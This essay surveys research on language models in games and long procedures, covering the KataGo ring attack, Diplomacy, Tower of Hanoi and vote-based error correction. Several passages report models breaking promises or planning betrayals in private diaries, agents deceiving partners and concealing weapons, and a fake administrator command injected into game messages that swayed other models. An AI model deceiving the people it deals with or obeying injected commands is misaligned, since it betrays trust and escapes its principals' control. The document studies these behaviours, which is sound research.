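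*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested four small language models in a new strategy game, using a harness that allowed only legal moves. All four played worse than a player choosing legal moves at random. One reason was that ending the turn is always legal. Two of the models averaged 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, compared with 2.8 for the random player, and ended their turns with units idle and money unspent.

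### How a weak player beats KataGo

Like a chess engine, KataGo has none of these problems, and it is far stronger than any human professional. Wang and colleagues nevertheless trained a program that beat it in more than 97% of games when KataGo was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. The program learned by playing against KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

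The attacking program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo fails to prevent in time. More search helps KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

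A single Elo rating cannot describe the attacker, because its 97% score against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, while its losses to amateurs would put it thousands of points below. KataGo's own rating describes its average strength well against ordinary opponents, who almost never create the ring. Suppose the ring came up in one ordinary game in 10,000. A test of 1,000 games would then have a 90% chance of missing it, but an opponent who knew how to create it could do so in nearly every game. Wang and colleagues conclude that better average performance does not by itself produce good worst-case performance.

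Training against the weakness has not removed it. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring attack won 65% of games against the retrained program. After more training, another variant won 56%, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The lower win rates suggest that the training made attacks harder to find, though people can handle all of these positions easily.

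## Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so a power that captures centres can build units, and a power that loses them has to disband some. Every game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Before each turn the players negotiate, openly or in private, and they don't have to keep their promises. Then they write secret orders for all their units, which take effect simultaneously. Players can lie, as in Werewolf, but in Diplomacy the orders soon become public, so anyone can compare them with what a player promised.

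A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Each unit has a strength of 1 and each valid support adds 1, according to the technology publication Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025). The stronger side wins, and luck plays no part. If a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich without support, their strengths are equal and the attack fails. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, France has a strength of 2 and takes Munich. But if Austria attacks Tyrolia in the same turn, the Italian support no longer counts. France's attack may therefore fail because Italy lied, Italy got the order wrong or Austria interfered.

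The best-known AI Diplomacy player, Meta's Cicero (2022), was not a general-purpose model. It combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a planning program, learned from many human games, and reached human level. Meta also built Diplodocus for the version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player recalls that Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets in the early game.

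### Turning the map into text

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) presented a harness that lets general-purpose models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. A rules program tracks the true position, and the harness describes it province by province. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, the text lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units with a route to each, and the nearest supply centres that Italy does not control.

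The example printed in the paper wrongly treats Tyrolia as a supply centre. It also gives a route from Venice to Vienna through Tyrolia and Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. The example may be only an illustration, but if models received text like this during games, some of their errors came from the harness.

The prompt also contains past orders and their results, the model's current goals, its rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and a private diary. The harness also lists the legal orders but, as stated in the instructions, leaves out support for other powers' units, which the model has to work out for itself.

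In the main experiments, each turn began with three rounds of messages. Every model then wrote a summary of what it had agreed, what it intended to do, and whether it meant to keep its agreements. Models were told that they would not see the full record of the negotiations when they wrote their orders, so the summary, a small compaction of that record, had to preserve whatever they would need. If a model took longer than 30 seconds, wrote an unreadable reply or gave an invalid order, the harness tried again, and if that also failed, the unit held.

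### Twenty games as France

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model from the French company Mistral. The games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score for a game is

score = Y + C + W × (Y_max − Y_win),

where Y is the year in which the model was eliminated, or the last possible year if it survived, and C is its number of supply centres at that point. W is 1 if the model won and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards an early win. The published scores fit years counted from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with five centres then gets 30 points, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

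| Model | Average score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | ±3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 | ±3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | ±2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 | ±2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | ±2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 | ±2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 | ±2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 | ±1.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 | ±1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 | ±1.0 |

France starts with three centres, so a model that kept them and did nothing else until 1925 would score 28. Gemma 3 barely improved on that. The top six models clearly did better than the bottom three, but the test can't rank the top six against each other. o3 leads Llama 3.3, a model with no thinking stage, by 3.1 points, with a margin of error of about ±4. If the true gap between o3 and Kimi K2 is 0.65 points, as the researchers report, detecting it would take about 1,100 games with each model. Since 20 games with o3 cost $250, o3's share alone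 would cost nearly $14,000.

The margins match 95% intervals, so o3's individual games typically landed about seven points from its average. The average does not show how the games varied. A model that wins half its games in 1915 and finishes the other half with five centres averages 41.5, and so does one that always ends with 16 or 17 centres and never wins.

Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, depending on the model, even though the harness listed most of the legal ones. If errors were independent, a power with eight units would give eight valid orders in 61% of turns at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. A unit given an invalid order holds its position, so a mistake usually wastes that unit's turn but doesn't lose the game. For most models, the number of invalid orders per turn grew as they gained units, but it hardly grew for o3 and o3-pro.

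### Opponents that never move

These games test several abilities at once. Yao and colleagues isolated planning in a simpler test, also part of SPIN-Bench. The model again plays France, but there is no negotiation, and the six other powers never move or build. The game stops after 20 years.

| Player | Supply centres at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 20 | won in 7 years |
| Human | 20 | won in 8 years |
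| o1 | 18 | won in 10 years |
| GPT-4o | 19 | won in 16 years |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16 | no win |
| GPT-4-turbo | 14 | no win |
| o3-mini | 13 | no win |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | no win |
| o1-mini | 8 | no win |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | no win |

In this test, the seven powers start with 22 centres between them and nobody owns or defends the other 12, so France could reach 15 just by moving into empty provinces. To take the last three it needs, France has to dislodge units that stand still, and each of those attacks requires just one correct support order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 turns and no opposition, and it finished with nine centres.

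Knowledge of the map doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a separate quiz, nearly all the models could say where units stood and which provinces were neighbours. They did much worse at combining such facts, for example to work out which provinces France could attack and how much support it would need. The table gives only one result per player, so small differences mean little. All of these models are also now old.

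### How far wording changes play

The models in the full game had a similar weakness. Many of the smaller ones ordered more than half their units to hold. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the training text contains little Diplomacy strategy. They tried three successively stronger prompts to get the models to hold less often.

The first prompt instructed models to support their own attacks before those of allies. The second included the claims that nearly every hold wastes a turn and that even a failed attack forces the enemy to defend. The third included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", an instruction to name the centres the model would capture, and more examples of support orders. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 45.8% with the first prompt, 40.8% with the second and 24.1% with the third. With the third prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, compared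 with three of ten before, and captured almost twice as many centres.

Ten games per prompt is a small sample. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 7% to 65% with the original prompt, and from about 55% to nearly 100% with the new one.

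If prompt wording can triple a model's wins, it is hard to judge the model's skill as a strategist. Part of the strategy came from the researchers, who had watched models lose by holding their units in place and wrote a remedy into the prompt. Harnesses that check moves similarly take over some of the model's work. But the prompt did not tell Devstral-Small which province to attack, and the models' move orders also succeeded more often with each new version of the prompt. The models must already have had some ability to plan attacks that the original prompt did not bring out.

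It is unclear whether the model also gained judgement. Holding is sometimes the right order, and a good player attacks or defends depending on the opponents. Small models that mostly hold are poor at punishing reckless attacks, so a prompt that demands constant attack works well against them. Games against players who exploit undefended centres would test the model's judgement. If Devstral-Small kept attacking in those games with the same prompt, the nine wins would mostly reflect obedience to advice that happened to suit the earlier opponents. Until then, the range of a model's results over several reasonable prompts describes its strategic ability better than any one score.

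A prompt's emphasis may matter as much as the information in it. The standard prompt published with the harness already includes instructions to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. If Mistral-Small held 58.9% of the time under that prompt, it was largely ignoring a plain instruction, and it began to comply when the instruction became more forceful and concrete. Every has since treated prompting as a skill, offering $1,000 to the person who could best prompt an agent to victory in its Diplomacy games.

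Smaller changes to the prompt helped too. With Devstral-Small playing all seven powers, more orders succeeded when the harness repeated the possible moves in a short list, and when it explained support orders and gave 12 examples. But the examples mostly improved ordinary moves and had little effect on support. Leaving out the record of past orders also helped, because models' earlier orders tended to influence their new ones. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that earlier errors in a history of running totals led to new ones.

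### Promises of peace and promises of help

Diplomacy also tests whether a model keeps its promises. Duffy and colleagues checked this for four models in eight games each, using two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first judge looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: not attacking the other power (defence), staying out of its conflicts (neutrality), joining an attack, and supporting its units. The second compared each promise with the orders that followed in the same turn. The table gives the percentage of promises that the second judge considered broken.

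| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

All four models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to attack or give support, but far fewer of their promises to stay neutral. The researchers take this as a sign that the models understand the strategic disadvantage of keeping a promise, since they seem to break the promises that would restrict them most.

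A simpler explanation is that promises of neutrality are easier to keep than promises of support. A power can stay neutral by having its units hold, but supporting another power requires a specific, correctly written order in a specific turn. A model that immediately forgot all its promises would therefore keep most of the peaceful ones and break most of the others. The harness adds to this effect because it replaces invalid orders with holds, and its list of orders does not include support for another power's unit. In the games of Yao and colleagues, models hardly ever gave such orders. In one game with negotiation, GPT-4o issued 205 orders to support its own attacks and only five to support another power's.

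Promises not to attack are better evidence of differences between models. Kimi K2 broke almost half of these promises, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fewer than a fifth. A unit that holds can't break such a promise, so Kimi K2 must usually have ordered something active when it broke one. Overall, Kimi K2 broke 51.2% of its promises and Gemini 35.2%. Kimi K2 also promised joint attacks more often, but this explains little of the gap, since it would still have broken about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises.

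The judges are a source of error. Three GPT-4o judges with different amounts of randomness agreed on 84% of 50 messages, but they would have agreed on about 68% by chance. Because the judges were copies of one model, their agreement shows that its verdicts are repeatable but doesn't show that they are correct.

The method also checks each promise only against the orders of the same turn, so it misses promises broken later. In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy pull back two armies and offered peace in return. Italy complied, but France invaded three turns later, in spring 1908. The method does not count this as a betrayal, although a player would.

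### Telling betrayal from forgetting

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know why it broke a promise, because a model that deceives its partners calls for different safeguards from one that loses track of its commitments. The second judge had to classify each broken promise as under pressure, opportunistic, strategic or chaotic, with no category for a forgotten promise or a badly written order. However, the harness records enough to tell these causes apart in most cases.

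| Private summary before the orders | Order given | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the promise and a plan to break it | Breaks it | Deliberate betrayal |
| Mentions the promise and a plan to keep it | The right support, in an invalid form | Failed order |
| Mentions the promise and a plan to keep it | Valid support, which an enemy attack cancels | Promise kept, without success |
| Mentions the promise and a plan to keep it | A valid order for something else | Change of mind, or a lapse |
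| Does not mention the promise | A valid order for something else | Probably forgetting |

The invasion of Italy shows why the summary has to mention the promise. Kimi K2 wrote in its diary that an army in Tuscany could move to Rome and disrupt Italy's southern holdings, so the attack was certainly deliberate. But the passage the researchers quote doesn't mention the 1906 agreement. Kimi K2 may have decided to break it or may have stopped considering it.

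An experiment could settle such cases better than a diary, and the harness has a suitable tool, called Critical State Analysis. Because whole games of Diplomacy are long and vary widely, Duffy and colleagues also save the position at one important moment and replay that turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This uses about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would, and 120 replays can cost less than $10.

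To study broken promises, researchers could replay a turn in which a model had promised support, first unchanged, then with a reminder of the promise next to the order form, and then with the exact support order also added to the list. If the model broke its promise in 70% of the unchanged replays and 40% of those with the reminder, forgetting would clearly explain a good part of the failures, since with 120 replays of each, the 95% margin on the 30-point difference would be about 12 points. Any further drop after adding the order to the list would suggest that the model had trouble with notation. Promises that it still broke with both aids would be the best candidates for betrayal. Because each replay lasts only one turn, the method cannot show how a commitment fades over many turns.

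Another replay experiment tested how easily one model can persuade another. It began from a position in 1920 in which all six other powers, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of talks to persuade them otherwise by a prescribed method. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command inserted into the message succeeded 31% of the time. An attempt counted as successful if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, but the experiment did not check whether that power's orders became friendlier.

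### Private plans in the studies of 2026

*When Agents Lie*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests three leading models in six simple games. In each of ten rounds, a model writes a private plan, makes a public announcement, and then acts. Where deception was most common, more than 90% of the broken announcements were ones the model had already planned in private to break, so forgetting is an unlikely cause. Honesty also depended heavily on the game. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. A rate of broken promises measured in Diplomacy may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's conduct elsewhere.

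Asking a model for a private plan may itself encourage it to scheme. To remove that influence, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, put copies of GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation where they could talk freely, with no mention of deception or strategy. They still classed many messages as deceptive, so the earlier results were not just a product of the prompts. The rate was highest among agents whose goals were fully aligned, at 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% among competitors. Agents with the same goals have little to gain from deceiving one another, so trying to win cannot fully explain the deception.

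In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a war in which each sees only part of the map and can send the other messages. The models announced 41% of their tank production but only 14% of their missile silos. This gap suggests they were concealing the more dangerous weapon, although the study's design can't fully separate concealment from forgetfulness, a limitation stated in the paper. Some messages were plainly misleading, since 28% of those that losing players sent near the end contained threats they couldn't carry out.

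### Strong models attack less when they can talk

Negotiation can also affect a player's consistency by making it less likely to act. Duffy and colleagues noticed that other powers stayed on good terms with o3 as its army grew, but not with Kimi K2. To test whether these good relations were holding o3 back, they repeated the test without messages. o3's lead over Kimi K2 rose from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) to 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

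Only the second lead is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that negotiation made the difference. That depends on the change in the lead, which is about 2.5 points. The two p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for that change, so a change this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

In SPIN-Bench, Yao and colleagues ran games with two to five language models sharing the seven powers, once without negotiation and once with it. The table shows the tested model's supply centres at the end of each game, in that order.

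| Models in the game | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

o1 lost ground in all four comparisons, while the two weaker planners gained in three. Each entry is a single game, so any one of them could be luck, but o1's losses are large and all in the same direction.

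In all four games, o1 attacked less often but more successfully with negotiation than without it. In the four-model game, it made 64 attacks without negotiation, of which 44% succeeded, and 12 with negotiation, of which 83% succeeded. Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction can disrupt the coherence of o1's planning, but less coherent planning would be expected to make a larger share of attacks fail.

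o1's messages point towards restraint. It urged peace about nine times as often as conflict, whereas DeepSeek R1 did the two about equally often and ended the four-model game with 16 centres whether or not it could negotiate. o1 may have talked itself into agreements that a winning player would have refused or broken. Or the long exchange of messages may simply have made it more cautious. Replaying the same turns with its agreements kept in the prompt but the rest of the conversation removed would help to separate the two.

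## Tower of Hanoi and other tests of following a known procedure

When a model loses at Diplomacy, it may have planned badly or failed to carry out a good plan, and the loss alone doesn't show which. A puzzle with a well-known solution makes it easier to tell. In the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes are stacked in order of size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

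To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The smallest number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, this gives

M(n) = 2^n − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. With an even number of disks, the player can solve the puzzle by repeating two steps. The first is to move the smallest disk one peg to the right, or back to the first peg if it is on the third. The second is to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Extra disks make the solution longer but hardly make any single move harder, so the puzzle can test how well a model follows a procedure over almost any number of moves.

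### Apple's experiment

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves restacking blocks.

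The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-thinking counterpart V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. The models could not use tools and had to write out the whole list of moves in one answer. A simulator then checked the list, and an answer with any wrong move failed.

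Claude with thinking solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy was close to zero with a few more. R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. As the puzzles grew past this point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They concluded that the models have trouble both finding a solution and following logical steps.

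The supplied algorithms make this weaker evidence than it seems. The Hanoi algorithm was recursive, so a model working through it by hand has to keep track of which smaller stacks it is in the middle of moving. The alternating rule above would have been much easier to follow. The Checkers Jumping algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution itself.

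A sharp fall in accuracy also doesn't require a sudden breakdown. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if the per-step accuracy p is constant, the chance s of a perfect solution changes as follows:

s(n + 1) = p × s(n)².

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success if the error rate per move stays the same. A model that solves six disks 90% of the time would then solve eight 65% of the time, ten 18% and twelve 0.1%. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, attributes sharp collapses on Hanoi to solutions longer than a model can track. But a constant error rate would also produce a steep drop, so the drop alone cannot establish such a limit.

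Constant accuracy does not fully explain these results, however. Claude sometimes got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but fewer than 50 into the twelve-disk puzzle. With constant accuracy, the first error would tend to come at about the same move in both. Similarly, in Zhao's experiments, described earlier, asking for more steps lowered accuracy even on the early ones.

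### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design caused the apparent failures. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens, but one for thirteen takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Models also sometimes cut their answers short, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

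He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles the models failed were impossible, because a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also noted that the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings. On Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. To rule out random sampling as the cause, they had R1 always output its most likely next token, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

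The early errors are the strongest part of this reply, because cutting a list of moves short doesn't explain a wrong move near its beginning. Lawsen also acknowledges in his corrected version that the collapse came well before the token limit. His program test shows that the models know the method, but not that they can carry it out, since a computer would run the program. Programs for Hanoi are also common enough that a model could have memorised one.

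Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, much as GPT-4o did in chess against the random player.

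The same researchers tested Gemini on River Crossing, using only solvable puzzles, and it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle can be solved in 197 repetitive crossings, with one pair staying in the boat and ferrying the others across one pair at a time. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the steps differ in kind.

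Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain such failures without any collapse of reasoning. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of earlier text. They suppose that small errors in attention add up in proportion to a task's length c, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

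accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.0001, their formula gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Accuracy stays high for longer under their formula and then drops faster. They tested it with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. It fitted most of the results well, and better than a constant error rate, but it failed completely in one case.

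### Execution without planning

The running-total task described earlier tests execution alone, because Sinha and colleagues supply both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the word to add on each turn). Even so, by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of seven smaller models answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having given every total correctly.

In separate tests of each part of the task, the models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly. But their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add each new number to their own previous total, even without a dictionary to consult. The difficulty therefore lay largely in state tracking.

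The altered histories described earlier differ only in their share of errors, so they separate the effect of past errors from the effect of longer text. Larger models coped much better with longer text, but not with past errors. Past errors may lead to more errors because training teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

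Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations for why earlier errors did not affect the thinking Qwen3 models. Their training rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also deletes their earlier reasoning, so they may work out each turn more independently. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because the last total contains everything it needs from earlier turns.

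Reasoning also let models handle many more words in a single turn. The table gives the largest number of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column converts this into an error rate, assuming independent errors.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
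| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six numbers. Each addition is an easier step than a move in a game, since a model can add numbers in any order.

Newer studies suggest that reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier errors. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and showed them a wrong draft before they answered. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with the draft than without one, even when it correctly judged the draft to be wrong, while Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice questions, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. With four options and one earlier mistake, a wrong answer chosen at random would repeat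 that mistake a third of the time.

Deleting mistakes does not always help either. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that agents repeated a failed action most often when the harness deleted the failed step and let them try again, and that deleting the step did not increase the number of tasks they completed. An agent that cannot see its failed attempt faces the same situation as before and has no reason to choose differently. In the running-total task, by contrast, a mistake affects only the text.

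Writing the state down can also help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept count reliably when they had a written counter. It contrasts this result with an earlier experiment by Pai and Xian, in which a model without a written counter lost its place during 196 dependent tool calls.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, using a harness that gave the model almost no history. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the alternating method, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the harness put into the next prompt. No rules program corrected the position, so an error would have carried over into every later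 call.

The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking stage, because it was the cheapest way to get a reliable result among the commercial models they compared. Its error rate on single moves stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This suggests that much of the trouble in Apple's experiment came from the growing length of the answer rather than the number of disks.

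The harness discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, and counted only the rest. Format errors included positions with a missing or duplicated disk. GPT-4.1-mini got about one in 1,000 short answers wrong, but about one in ten of those longer than roughly 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model did not apply the rule that only the top disk on a peg can move. It counted three moves as legal where the method should leave only one, and kept going over them until it ran out of tokens.

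The harness then sampled answers to the same step until one answer had k more votes than any other. To find the chance of a wrong decision, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong votes agree. Having all wrong votes agree is the worst case, because wrong votes split among different answers are less likely to win.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins after w wrong votes. It contains w + k right votes, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The wrong answer wins this mirrored sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the right answer is also (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win overall. The two chances add up to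 1, so

error per step = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

The next table applies this to the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99, where p/(1 − p) is 99.

| Lead required (k) | Error per step | Chance of a faultless run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

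One more vote per step raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. Each increase in k makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the number of votes per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 in the actual run, which ended without a wrong move. This was enough because GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was below 1%. A 95% chance of success at k = 3 requires an error rate under about 1 in 274.

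However, the votes were not fully independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting, which would almost never happen if every step were equally easy. In the wrong answers to that step, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Discarding malformed answers reduced such repeated errors, which the researchers consider more important than the small effect on the average error rate.

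In the running-total task, voting helped only slightly. One likely reason is that all the votes on a turn came from the same conversation, so a wrong total in it would affect every vote.

### Why the steps have to be separable

Voting worked on Hanoi partly because a short description of the disks is enough to choose the next move. In Diplomacy, the right order may depend on a promise made several turns ago, and a harness that drops the history would lose it. Each Hanoi step also has exactly one right answer under the given method, so correct votes are identical. In chess, several moves may be equally good, so votes for good moves would be split and a common mistake could get the most votes.

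Larger steps cause a similar problem. If each call covered 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of answers would be entirely right, and at 1,000 moves only 0.004% would be. The number of calls needed to collect enough matching answers therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Someone also has to supply the method and divide the task into steps. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide the task themselves, with promising results, but they leave open which tasks can be divided this way.

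Voting can fail even on a task with separable steps if one step is too hard. Under the formula, the right answer is more likely to win only when p is above 0.5. If the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, raising k from 3 to 10 lowers the right answer's chance of winning the vote from 23% to under 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour. They supplied a procedure that requires no search. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs. "Voting" requires a lead of three votes, and "lookahead" is their own method.

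| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per step (%) | Voting (%) | Lookahead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. Length alone can't explain this pattern. With 15, the model was wrong more than half the time on a few steps and nearly always right on the rest. Other models had trouble with largely different steps.

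Most of these errors came from copying the board rather than choosing the move. When a row contained many checkers of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. A harness could discard any board with the wrong number of checkers, as Meyerson and colleagues did when disks were missing. Pushkin and Abbé did not check for this, so their results may understate how much voting can help.

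The lookahead method instead gives the model a little more context. When the votes on a step disagree, the harness prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the one before it. It keeps only the answers that match the moves already made and takes its votes on the disputed step from them. On the hardest step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when its eight moves began at that step, 74% when they began one step earlier, and 100% when they began two steps earlier. But with 17 checkers of each colour, a solution took about 44 million tokens, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting.

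## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two ways of remembering

In the Tower of Hanoi, a harness can throw away most of the history. Doing so is much riskier in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player first has to discover, because the screen does not show what the player has learned so far. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that made the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses that differed in what they let the model remember. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

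### Games without instructions

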